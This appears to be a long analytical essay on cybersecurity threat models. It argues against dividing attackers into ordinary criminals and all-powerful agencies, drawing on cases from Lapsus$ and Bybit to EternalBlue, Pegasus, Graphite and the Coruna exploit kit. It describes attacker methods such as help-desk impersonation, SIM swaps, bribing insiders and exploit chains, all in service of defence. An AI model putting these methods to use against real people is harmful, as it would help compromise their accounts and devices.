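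Delaying an agency can be enough when a secret only has to be kept for a short time. If organizers need to hide the location of a protest until Saturday, an agency that breaks into their phones the following Monday is too late. It may still learn who attended, so the organizers would need another way to protect the names. Someone who deletes old messages loses less in a break-in than someone who keeps ten years of them, which is also why Valsorda cared about protecting old messages.

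### Mass surveillance and targeted operations

At $100 or $10,000 each, the agency in the example still has to choose its targets. Mass surveillance doesn't require that choice, because an agency that can copy unencrypted messages from a cable may pay a fraction of a cent per person and can later search the messages for people it had never heard of. Encrypting the messages forces it to break into phones or computers, which costs much more per person. Anura, who also commented on Mickens's joke in 2015, described the purpose of encryption as raising the cost "until targeted surveillance is all they can do."

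Schneier makes the same distinction in his 2025 essay on threat modeling under authoritarianism. He thinks a government that targets a prominent person by name will almost certainly get that person's data. It can hack their phone, raid their home, or force banks, phone companies and cloud services to hand over records, possibly including backups of things the person has deleted. For everyone else, the main danger is mass surveillance, which can single them out at a border or a protest even though nobody was looking for them in particular.

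Road Runner suspected that Mickens chose the Mossad because few readers think it cares about them, so they can laugh and move on. If he had named the NSA, they would have had to consider an agency that collects data about nearly everybody. The claim that defense is futile is weakest for this kind of collection, because encrypted messaging, which is ordinary and free, defeats part of what the most capable agencies do.

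Encryption defeats only part of a government's surveillance. Services such as Signal and WhatsApp hide the contents of a message, but Schneier warns that information about who is messaging whom, and when, has to stay unencrypted for the system to work. Governments also hold tax returns, travel records and other data that people must give them by law. And an official who takes someone's phone and makes them unlock it doesn't need to break the encryption. Schneier's suggestions include removing sensitive material and apps beforehand, or leaving the phone at home. He notes that border officials have turned people away for carrying an obvious burner phone.

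Schneier also describes a situation in which the budget argument would fail. The example assumed one agency with one list, but an authoritarian government could assign an official to every neighborhood or apartment building. Each official would find it worthwhile to read every resident's posts and messages, so people who could never have interested a national agency would be high on a local official's list. In Schneier's view, their only defense would be to limit what they do online.

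Evan, who made the earlier prediction about blurring lines, gave another reason to make data harder for agencies to get. The more time and staff each break-in takes, the less likely an employee is to do it for personal reasons. An employee may be able to read an ex-partner's email if it takes one search, but will have trouble explaining a month of work by a team of hackers.

### How agencies usually get in

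In January 2016 Rob Joyce, head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, told a security conference how to keep government hackers out. In his talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), he said that governments do not mostly depend on zero-days, contrary to popular belief. He said other ways in are "easier, less risky, and more productive" (quoted in Schneier, *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, 2016), though people imagine a "master skeleton key" (quoted in Engadget, *Zero-day exploits aren't as important to the NSA as you think*, 2016).

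Many of these other ways in are familiar. GovTech's report mentions emails written to trick a particular person into opening a malicious attachment, and SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a badly built website and the database runs them. Joyce said it was easier and less risky to wait for known bugs in systems nobody had updated, according to Hackett (2016) in *NSA Top Hacker*. Markman, in *Fast-Forward*, adds passwords written directly into scripts and devices, outdated protocols, and suppliers who ask for special access to fix something over the weekend.

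Joyce divided a break-in into stages. The attackers study the network, get into one machine, make sure they can stay there, install tools, move to other machines, and collect what they came for. A defender can stop them at any stage, so a stolen password doesn't have to end in disaster. His advice, as eWeek reported it, included using a second login factor, updating promptly, shutting down unused services, and watching for unusual behavior by logged-in users. He also told organizations not to rely on users always making the right decision, because even experts make mistakes. Most of this advice is ordinary diligence adapted to an organization.

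The talk also supports the first premise. Joyce said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without a zero-day. A company with 50,000 computers has far more chances to leave one unprotected than someone with one phone and one laptop, and attackers can wait until it does.

There are reasons to distrust advice from someone whose job is breaking in. Hackett noticed that Joyce left out packet injection, which Joyce's unit used to slip malicious code into a target's ordinary internet traffic. Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had worked for the NSA, asked on Twitter whether Joyce's admirers would trust their boss's boss on cybersecurity. Schneier (2016), in *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense*, guessed that the NSA believed its methods were too sophisticated for the advice to slow it down much, but that the advice would hinder Chinese and Russian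 hackers more. A commenter on that post, Nick P, complained that the advice protected only the upper layers of a computer and ignored the hardware implants in the NSA's catalog.

Three later intrusions by other countries' hackers do support Joyce's account of how agencies work. The first was by a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and that the American government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In November 2023, the group began trying common passwords on Microsoft accounts and guessed the one for an old test account that had no second factor. Through that account it gained control of an old test application with far too much access to Microsoft's corporate systems, which it used to read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft noticed the break-in in January 2024 and disclosed it a week later.

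Earlier in 2023, Microsoft's own researchers had published figures on how well a second factor works. That ordinary precaution would have stopped the Russian hackers at the first step, when they got into a forgotten test account. The operation was not ordinary throughout, since getting from that account to the executives' email took skill.

The second intrusion, in 2023, also involved Microsoft. Hackers linked to China obtained a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a user has logged in. Anyone with the key could forge that proof and read mail on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, without a password or a second factor. The hackers read the mail of more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

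The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts set up to study major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred." The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it years earlier. It was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it work on company and government accounts too. The board found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key.

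None of the 500 victims could have prevented this by being careful. The futility claim was practically true for them, but not for Microsoft, which could have replaced an old key even if it was no match for Chinese intelligence in general. The case also complicates the budget example. Making each phone more expensive to break into does little if an agency can get one key that opens everyone's mail, so providers have to protect such keys far better than any single account.

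Detection mattered here too. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and written its own rule to flag unusual mailbox access. It told Microsoft, which then shut the hackers out everywhere. Without that alert, the hackers might have kept reading mail for much longer than the roughly six weeks the board described.

The third case is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and many others abroad. At some of these companies the hackers collected call records in bulk and listened to the calls of selected people, so they combined mass surveillance with targeted operations. In August 2025, security agencies from 13 countries, including the NSA, reported jointly that the hackers were having considerable success with publicly known flaws and that investigators had not seen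 them use any zero-days. The flaws they listed included one in Cisco's network equipment for which a fix had been available since 2018.

Customers could not install that update for their phone company, but they could encrypt what they sent through its network. In December 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging because of the campaign, and the government's cybersecurity agency recommended it specifically for senior officials and politicians likely to interest the Chinese hackers. This contradicts the futility claim, since the government was recommending a free app to people whom a major intelligence agency was after. With the app, the agency has to hack a person's phone to read the messages, though the app doesn't protect someone whose phone has already been hacked.

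### When the easy way is closed

Someone who believes the futility claim can accept all of this and still argue that the cases show only that agencies don't waste effort. On this view, agencies guess passwords because it works. If Microsoft had put a second factor on the test account, the Russian hackers would have tried another account, and if every account had one, they would have tried a zero-day or bribed an employee.

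The Mossad's pager operation against Hezbollah is probably the best example of an agency taking the harder way. Hezbollah gave up phones because they were too easy to track, so the Mossad set up a false supply chain for pagers across several countries. Midnight Blizzard also kept going after Microsoft discovered it. In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group was using secrets from the stolen emails to try to get into more systems. Its password guessing in February had risen to as much as ten times the January level. This was mostly more of the same, and showed persistence more than ingenuity. But it fits the lesson that the security researcher Nicholas Weaver, quoted by Schneier, took from Joyce's talk, that such attackers keep trying and will use even a brief gap in the defenses.

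The objection holds for some targets, but the futility claim is true only if it holds for nearly all of them, and the budget makes that unlikely. An agency that had planned to hack 10,000 people for $100 each cannot afford to switch to a $10,000 attack for all of them, so it will use the more expensive attack on the people it wants most. Defense can be worthwhile even for people who are likely to face that attack, as it was for the small business in the earlier example.

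How often agencies take the harder path is an open question. Answering it would require a list of targets whose defenses had blocked an agency at least once, with a record of what the agency did next, and no such list seems to be public. Google found in its study of login checks that some targeted attackers persist, but it didn't identify them as agencies or follow the people they failed to reach. The other evidence is a collection of cases, and secrecy affects which ones become public.

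One effect is to make agencies look less sophisticated than they are. Suppose an agency carries out 80 break-ins by easy methods and 20 by hard ones, and defenders discover half the easy ones but only a tenth of the hard ones. The public then hears about 40 easy break-ins and 2 hard ones, so hard methods seem to account for about 5 percent of break-ins when the true share is 20 percent. Joyce's talk doesn't have this problem, because he knew what his own unit did, but he had reasons to be selective.

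Secrecy also hides the agencies' failures, which makes them look more powerful than they are. When an agency tries a password, meets a second factor and gives up, the target sees at most an ordinary failed login. The agency won't announce the failure, whereas agents gave a television interview about the pagers, a spectacular success. Successes that stay hidden have the opposite effect, and nobody outside the agencies can say which effect is larger.

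Some of the publicity is also deliberate. Goodfriend writes that Israel meant the exploding pagers and walkie-talkies to send the message that it is "an omnipotent security state." People who believe it may stop defending themselves because they see no point, which would again leave them open to attacks that cost the agency $100 per person.

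## Attackers who fit neither group

For people whom no intelligence agency wants, the advice to stop worrying depends on the exhaustiveness claim, and intermediate adversaries would refute it.

An attacker fits neither group if ordinary diligence wouldn't reliably stop them and they lack a leading intelligence agency's capabilities. The first condition means they would have a good chance of succeeding even against a target that had taken every ordinary precaution. This excludes criminals who get in because the victim skipped a precaution, such as those who attacked Change Healthcare through a portal without a second factor. The second condition means they couldn't build a false supply chain for pagers or combine four zero-days against an iPhone, so a defense the target can afford might well work.

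Both conditions depend on who the target is. A man who could not get into a stranger's email may know his wife's password and the name of her first school, which makes him an intermediate attacker against her, though he is an ordinary one against the stranger.

### Five differences between attackers

The two-tier split ranks attackers on a single scale, from the spammer at the bottom to the Mossad at the top. That works if attackers who are strong in one way are also strong in the others. But attackers differ in at least five ways: skill, money, the access they have before they start, patience, and fear of being caught. Less fear makes an attacker stronger, since someone who doesn't fear arrest will try things a more cautious attacker would avoid.

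The ratings below are rough judgments, and individual attackers vary a lot.

| Attacker | Skill | Money | Access at the start | Patience | Fear of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | Low | Low | None | Low | Moderate |
| Ransomware crew | Mixed, but for hire | High | Bought from others | Moderate | Low if abroad |
| Lapsus$ | High at deception | Moderate | None | Low | Very low |
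| North Korean thieves | High | A government's | None, or a job | High | Very low |
| Insider | Any | Low | A job | High | High |
| Abusive partner | Low | Low | Passwords, phone, home | High | Often low |
| Leading agency | Very high | Very high | Varies | Very high | Fears exposure |

### Criminals who buy what they lack

In a typical ransomware operation, one group writes the software and runs a website where it publishes stolen data. Other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the break-ins and usually keep 70 to 80 percent of the ransom. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026), a group called The Gentlemen offers affiliates 90 percent to lure them away from its rival Qilin. The founder of The Gentlemen apparently led one of Qilin's best affiliate crews until a dispute over an unpaid share.

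Affiliates don't have to break in themselves either, because access brokers sell entry to networks they have already broken into. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found at least $14 million in payments to these brokers in 2025, according to @IT's *ランサムウェア「身代金総額は減った」が攻撃は増加、“中小”が狙われている?* (2026). It traced about $820 million in ransoms that year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. On these figures, criminals paid brokers less than two cents for every dollar they collected in ransom. Some payments surely went untraced, but access seems cheap, so an affiliate with money doesn't need much skill.

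Ransomware groups listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the security company Check Point cited in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). The listings came from 117 groups, up from 91 the quarter before. These are the criminals' own claims. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the same quarter, of which the victims had confirmed only 247. But the lists may also leave out victims who pay quickly.

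A growing share of victims refuse to pay. Chainalysis estimates that 28 percent paid in 2025, the lowest rate it has recorded, and Coveware, a company that helps victims respond, now puts the rate below one in four. The average payment in the latest quarter was just over $1 million and the median was $400,000, according to Help Net Security.

Not all of these criminals are intermediate adversaries. Nord Security found that ransomware crews still get in mostly through stolen passwords, accounts without a second factor, and flaws that victims haven't fixed. Ordinary diligence would have stopped many of these break-ins. But it was not enough in 2025, when the group Cl0p used a zero-day in Oracle's business software in attacks that affected hundreds of organizations, according to @IT.

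Better basic security may be pushing some criminals into the middle ground between the two groups. *Ransomware, extortion groups adapt as payment rates reach historic lows* (Help Net Security, 2025) reports Coveware's view that attackers now spend more on each break-in, so they need richer victims. Many of those victims already install updates and control access well, so the attackers bribe employees or trick the help desk instead.

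### Teenagers on the phone

Lapsus$ was a loose group with eight to ten known members, some of them minors, mainly in Britain and Brazil. In 2021 and 2022 it broke into well-defended companies and government agencies around the world. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) reports that investigators saw no use of zero-days by Lapsus$ or the several similar groups it covers.

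Their main skill was deception. They collected employees' names, pictures, job titles and answers to security questions, then phoned the support desk and persuaded someone to reset a password. If logins had to be confirmed on an employee's phone, the attackers sent requests repeatedly, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one. They also posed as police officers and sent online services fake emergency requests for personal data.

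Lapsus$ could also get around text-message codes with a SIM swap. The attacker gets a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card in the attacker's phone, so the codes arrive there. Lapsus$ offered phone company employees as much as $20,000 a week to do this. A researcher told the Cyber Safety Review Board that some shop employees did it for $500 to $1,000.

Text-message codes do little to protect someone whose phone number the attacker has taken over. The board concluded that common second factors were not sufficient for most organizations or consumers facing this kind of attack. Authenticator apps and physical tokens protected organizations better, and security keys worked best. Anyone can buy a security key, so ordinary diligence is still part of the defense. But an employee with a security key remains exposed if the help desk will enroll a new device for anyone with a convincing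 story.

Lapsus$ was hard to deter because its members hardly seemed to worry about being caught. An intelligence agency would have kept its attacks secret, but Lapsus$ announced its own on a public channel with tens of thousands of followers and held polls on whom to attack next. The group once lost access to a company by boasting about the break-in before it had finished copying the data. It also demanded that one technology company remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its product, whereas an ordinary thief might have asked only for money.

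The police eventually arrested several members, but the board noted that lighter penalties for minors may encourage them to reoffend. One researcher had seen a future member, then aged 11 or 12, posting about breaking into networks.

Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young English speakers, used similar methods. In April 2025 it attacked the British retailer Marks and Spencer, which had to stop taking online orders for more than six weeks. Archie Norman, the company's chairman, told Parliament that the attackers had got in by impersonating someone, with a third party involved. The company estimated that the attack would cost it about £300 million in operating profit. In July the police arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over this and two other attacks on retailers.

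Coveware reported later that year that other groups had started tricking help desks, which two years earlier had been mostly Scattered Spider's method. Arresting Scattered Spider's members therefore doesn't help much to stop it.

### A government that robs companies

North Korea's hackers work for a government, and some belong to its military intelligence service, but they don't fit neatly with the Mossad. People usually conclude that agencies don't concern them because they have no secrets a government would want, and that reasoning doesn't hold for a government that wants money. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports Chainalysis's estimate that the country took roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency that year, about 59 percent of the $3.4 billion stolen.

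About three quarters of that came from a single theft in February 2025, when thieves took around $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea within a week. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only when several people approved, each using a separate device. The thieves broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose website Bybit used to prepare its transfers, and changed the site's code. Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, but their devices signed an instruction that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

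Bybit's precautions went well beyond the ordinary, and the thieves had the patience to get around them through a supplier. But all the approvers relied on the same website, so one change to its code fooled them all. A separate tool that decoded the instruction before anyone signed it could have exposed the fraud and prevented the theft.

North Koreans also get into companies by applying for jobs. They work remotely under stolen or invented identities and send their wages home. KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired one of them after four video interviews and a background check. It caught him when his new work laptop began loading malware.

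In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans pose as American workers. She kept the employers' laptops in her home so the workers could operate them from abroad while appearing to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme involved more than 300 companies and brought in $17 million.

Strong passwords don't keep out an attacker whom the company has hired and given a password. The threat of prosecution also does little to deter such workers, because they are abroad and a government protects them. Employers can still check identities in person, refuse to send laptops to unexpected addresses, and limit what new employees can access.

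### Insiders

Most insiders are genuine employees who misuse the access their jobs give them. They may have little money and no skill at breaking in. The disgruntled former employee whom Bellovin excludes from his handbook is close to this type, and becomes an insider if the company forgets to close his account.

The NSA failed to stop such an attacker in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator, copied a large number of the agency's secret documents and gave them to journalists. Under the two-tier split, a single contractor ranks far below the NSA, but Snowden already had access to much of what he wanted. The agency responded with a rule that two people must take part when an administrator handles sensitive data.

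Outsiders can also buy an insider's help. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support workers to copy data on nearly 70,000 customers. Stronger customer passwords would not have prevented the theft. The criminals could use the data to impersonate Coinbase, and they demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay.

Insiders usually have more to fear than other attackers, because their employer knows their names and often where they live. A log of who opened which file may deter an ordinary employee, but it would hardly deter a North Korean working under a false name. Someone who treats both as "insiders" would overestimate the log's deterrent effect.

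### Partners who know the password

An abusive partner may have less technical skill than any other attacker in the table. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held group discussions with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York and interviewed 50 professionals who help survivors, such as social workers, lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks they heard about needed only basic computer skills.

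Twenty-eight participants described victims who had shared their passwords as a sign of trust while the relationship was still good. Other victims gave them up under threats or violence. Some abusers had bought the victim's phone or held the account in their own name, so they could read the phone bill, track the phone's location or cut off the service. At least ten participants knew of abusers who gave a phone to a child they shared with the victim, which let the abusers monitor the home after a separation.

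Freed and colleagues use the term "UI-bound adversary" (UI means user interface) for someone who logs in like the real user and does only what the ordinary menus and buttons allow. This attacker doesn't exploit a software flaw, so updates don't help. Two-factor authentication can make things worse. Some abusers took over a victim's account and then set up a second factor on their own phone, which locked the owner out.

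The strong password that Mickens prescribes against a former partner would have helped some of these survivors. Twenty-six participants reported that abusers had "hacked" accounts, often by guessing a password or the answers to security questions from what they knew about the victim. A random password and false answers to the questions would stop the guessing. These measures would not help a victim whose partner demands the password or owns the account. At least seven survivors said their abusers got into every new account they opened.

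Defending against a partner can also be dangerous. If a victim removes spying software or changes a password, the abuser may notice and become violent. Rosanna Bellini points out that tools against phishing and fraud are mostly designed to stop attackers who want money, and can miss a partner who wants control.

The study can't show how common each kind of attack is, because the survivors were all women who had gone to the city's centers for help, and the numbers are counts of how many participants raised a subject. But it shows that someone with no special skill or money can defeat ordinary precautions, and other people can still help the victim. In *Is my phone hacked?*, Freed, Havron and colleagues studied a service in which trained technologists meet with survivors to work through their particular situations.

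### Whether most people can ignore them

Someone who defends the two-tier split can accept all of these cases and reply that most people will never face such an attacker. A rule of thumb can have exceptions, and one that covered every kind of attacker would be too long to remember.

The ransomware figures partly support this reply. Comparitech counted 1,066 claimed attacks in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about 4,300 a year. The country has roughly six million businesses with employees, so the average chance that a business appears in such a count is about 0.07 percent a year. Even if the true number were five times as high, the chance would be far below the 3 percent at which the heavy defense became worthwhile for the invented small business. A private person without large cryptocurrency holdings has even less reason to fear a ransomware crew or Lapsus$.

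But averages are a poor guide for organizations that attackers prefer. A hospital can't easily close while it restores its computers. A cryptocurrency exchange holds money that thieves can move within minutes. Suppose an exchange could lose $1.5 billion, as Bybit did, and a $10 million yearly defense would stop half of such thefts. The defense would pay for itself if, without it, the exchange had more than a 1.3 percent chance of such a loss each year.

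Suppliers may underestimate the danger most, because their attackers may be after someone else. The thieves broke into Safe to rob Bybit. In January 2022 attackers compromised the computer of a support worker at an outside contractor to get into Okta, a login company, and the board concluded that their targets were Okta's customers. A small contractor that considers only its own secrets and money would conclude that no capable attacker has a reason to target it.

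Among the attackers private people face, abusive partners are the hardest to treat as exceptions. Freed and colleagues cite a survey which found that one in three American women and one in six men experience partner violence at some point in their lives. Not all of that violence involves phones or accounts, but even a small fraction of those victims would be a very large number of people.

A person's risk also changes over time. Attackers gain a reason to bribe a shop assistant who takes a job at a phone company, or to impersonate an office worker who is promoted to administrator. *Stories from survivors* (Matthews, Woelfer and colleagues, 2017) divides partner abuse into three phases: physical control, escape and life apart. A secret new email account might provoke an abuser who still checks the victim's phone every evening, but it could be a sensible precaution once the victim lives elsewhere.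 Under the two-tier split, the victim would get the same advice in all three phases, because the abuser always counts as an ordinary attacker.

### Defenses that drop out of the plan

The two-tier split can lead planners to wrongly reject defenses that work mainly against intermediate adversaries. Someone using the split is likely to ask whether a new defense is needed against ordinary criminals and whether it would stop an intelligence agency. If the answer to both is no, the defense looks like a waste of money. Valsorda gave up his long-term PGP key partly because of this reasoning, and in his case it may have been right.

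A help desk can refuse to reset a password until the employee's manager confirms the request or the employee appears in person. This check would have obstructed one of Lapsus$'s favorite methods, but the two-tier split makes it seem pointless, because spammers don't phone help desks and an agency could find another way in. Calling the employee back is a weaker check, because an attacker who has taken over the employee's number with a SIM swap will answer the call.

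Offline backups are copies that an organization keeps disconnected from its network, where an intruder can't encrypt or delete them. They can let a hospital restore its records without paying a ransom, but they don't keep intruders out or stop a spy who only wants to read the files. They also help less when criminals skip the encryption and threaten to publish what they stole, as Qilin and The Gentlemen now sometimes do. Coveware found in 2025 that 19 percent of victims whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid.

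Separation of duties means that no single person can complete a dangerous action, such as moving a large sum or copying a whole database. It protects against employees who take bribes, impostors who get hired, and honest employees who are tricked. The Bybit theft shows how it can fail, because requiring several approvals adds little protection if all the approvers rely on the same screen.

The help-desk check mostly takes up employees' time. If each of a company's 10,000 employees needs one password reset a year and the check adds ten minutes, the company loses about 1,700 hours a year, or about £50,000 at £30 an hour. For a company that could lose £300 million, as Marks and Spencer expected to, the check is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than one in 6,000. A company that considers only spammers and the Mossad would have no reason to do this calculation.

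## How intelligence-grade tools reach other attackers

A gang that could never find four iPhone zero-days itself can still use them if it gets someone else's exploit. An exploit is code, so a copy works as well as the original, and the person running it doesn't need to understand it. Attackers sometimes get these tools after someone steals them from an agency and publishes them, but more often a company builds tools of similar quality and sells them.

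### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files over a network. An attacker who could reach a vulnerable computer could run any program on it, without a password and without the owner clicking on anything. Former officials told The Washington Post that the agency had used it for more than five years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who was in the group or how it got the tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft software. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14.

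WannaCry began on May 12, 59 days after the fix. The ransomware used EternalBlue to spread by itself, with each infected computer searching for others that had the same flaw. Within days it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services, and officials estimated that it led to 19,000 canceled appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

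NotPetya followed on June 27. The same two governments blamed Russia's military, which had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting software package. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but victims who paid had no way to get their files back. It spread far beyond Ukraine, and companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drugmaker Merck lost hundreds of millions of dollars each. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

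Hardly any of these victims can have interested the NSA. The people who used EternalBlue against them had their own aims, and a program that spreads by itself infects any vulnerable machine it can reach. The two-tier split misses this danger because it treats an agency's tools as a threat only to the people the agency targets. Using EternalBlue sparingly could help keep victims from discovering it, but it could still be stolen for as long as the agency kept it.

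The same history shows the value of ordinary diligence. A Windows computer with the March update was immune to EternalBlue, and Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the infected health service organizations could have protected themselves with fairly simple measures. NotPetya was harder to stop because it also copied passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including ones with the update. Its first victims were infected when they installed an update to their accounting software, which is normally a sensible precaution.

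### Spyware for governments

Most governments have no equivalent of the NSA, but they can buy mercenary spyware. To take over a modern phone, the seller usually needs a chain of exploits. The first runs the attacker's code inside the program that opens a message or web page. That program runs in a sandbox that keeps it away from other apps' data, so a second exploit has to break out. A third takes control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which lets the attacker install the spyware. When Apple or Google fixes one of the flaws these exploits use, the seller has to find or buy a replacement. The customer pays for a service that keeps working and takes little technical skill to use.

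The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli company NSO Group, which can read messages, record conversations and track a phone's location. The New York Times reported in 2016 that NSO charged a government $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, plus a yearly maintenance fee. A hundred more targets cost $800,000. Before maintenance, the first ten phones cost $115,000 each and the next hundred cost $8,000 each. These prices are old, but they show why a customer who has already paid for the system might use it on people of minor interest.

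Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed Pegasus in 2016 after Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights activist, sent the researchers suspicious links he had received by text message. He was protected because he hadn't tapped on them. That caution would not have helped against FORCEDENTRY, a later Pegasus exploit that Citizen Lab caught in 2021. According to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026), it arrived as crafted PDF files over iMessage and required no click.

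Graphite is a newer product from Paragon, which was also founded in Israel, in 2019. Citizen Lab's *Paragon’s Spyware* cites a description of Graphite as giving access to a phone's messaging apps without taking over the rest of the phone. That access is enough to get around encrypted messaging.

Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* describes what the researchers found on two journalists' iPhones after Apple warned the owners in April 2025. One belonged to a prominent European journalist who asked to remain anonymous. That phone's logs recorded repeated contact with a server that matched a fingerprint the researchers had already linked to Graphite. The logs also contained an unfamiliar iMessage account from around the same time, and Citizen Lab concluded that the attacker had used it to infect the phone without the journalist seeing anything. The infection dated from January and early February,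 and Apple's fix came out on February 10, so the journalist could have followed all the usual security advice and still been infected.

The other iPhone belonged to Ciro Pellegrino, who runs the Naples newsroom of the Italian news site Fanpage.it. The researchers found the same iMessage account in his logs, which showed that someone had targeted him, though they did not confirm a successful infection. Each customer of a spyware company normally has its own servers and accounts, so the researchers concluded that one customer had targeted both journalists.

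Researchers could not identify which Paragon customer had used its Graphite spyware against the journalist Ciro Pellegrino. An Italian parliamentary committee confirmed that the government had used Graphite on Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, two activists who rescue migrants at sea, but said it could not determine who had targeted Pellegrino's editor, Francesco Cancellato. Paragon's customers do not need to be able to find iPhone zero-days themselves, so some of them are intermediate adversaries even though they are governments.

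### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the count at 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google could attribute 42 of the 90, some only as "likely".

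| User | Zero-days | Share of all 90 | Share of the 42 attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spyware vendors and their customers | 18 | 20% | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 17% | 36% |
| Criminals after money | 9 | 10% | 21% |
| Unknown | 48 | 53% | n/a |

For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. Governments are still behind most of the 33 zero-days in the first two rows, because most of the vendors Google tracks sell mainly to governments. Through these vendors, many more governments can now use zero-days than can find them on their own.

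The nine zero-days used by criminals are a bigger problem for the two-tier split. They include the flaws in Oracle's business software that an attacker using the Cl0p name began exploiting by August 9, weeks before a fix existed. Charrier and colleagues also saw a criminal group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp break in with a zero-day for the first time. Other attackers used the same flaw in the same period, possibly including a group that both spies and steals.

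The totals are rough. Google can count only the zero-days that somebody discovered and disclosed, and careful attackers are harder to catch. Google also counts individual flaws, so a phone exploit that chains three flaws adds three to the total even if the attacker uses it on one person. Cl0p's Oracle campaign added about as many and reached hundreds of organizations.

### Coruna

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces an iPhone exploit kit from a spyware company's customer to suspected Russian spies and then to thieves, although companies like NSO say they sell only to governments. The kit's 23 exploits formed five complete chains and worked on iPhones running software released between September 2019 and December 2023.

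Google first saw part of it in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it. The exploits were in unusual web code that identified the visitor's phone model and software version, then loaded a matching exploit. The exploit Google recovered used a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024.

That summer, Google found the same web code hidden on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including shops and local services. The code delivered the same exploits, but only to selected iPhone users in a particular area. Google attributes this campaign to a group it suspects of spying for Russia.

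At the end of the year, the kit appeared on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to switch to an iPhone. These sites attacked any iPhone user who visited, wherever they were. The program they installed looked for cryptocurrency wallets and searched the owner's notes for phrases such as "bank account". The thieves, who operated from China, had left a test version on one site with the developers' internal names still readable. Google learned from it that the kit was probably called Coruna.

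There is strong evidence that all three groups used the same kit, because Google recovered the code at each stage. It is unclear how the kit passed between them, but Google infers from its spread that there is an active market in second-hand exploits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company iVerify saw similarities between the kit and tools from groups affiliated with the American government. Two of the exploits also use flaws from Operation Triangulation, but this is weak evidence of a common author, since Kaspersky had exposed the operation in 2023 and other developers could have studied the flaws afterwards.

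A thief inside a supplier could start the spread of intelligence-grade tools to other attackers. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor, pleaded guilty to stealing hacking tools meant for the US government and its allies and selling them to a Russian broker. Evan, the commenter on Schneier's blog, had predicted something similar in 2015.

Coruna may not be unusual. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, also from Google, describes another iPhone exploit chain that several spyware vendors and suspected state groups have used since November 2025 against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

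### Lockdown Mode

Apple's Lockdown Mode is a defense specifically against mercenary spyware. Fortune (2022) reported at its launch that it was for the "very few" users with reason to worry. It removes features that attackers use to reach the phone. Engadget's *iPhone Lockdown Mode* explains that it blocks most message attachments and link previews, restricts the code that web pages can run, and refuses FaceTime calls from people the owner hasn't recently called. A locked phone also won't exchange data over a cable. An attack that needs no click works only if the phone automatically processes something from a stranger, so processing less gives the attacker fewer flaws to use.

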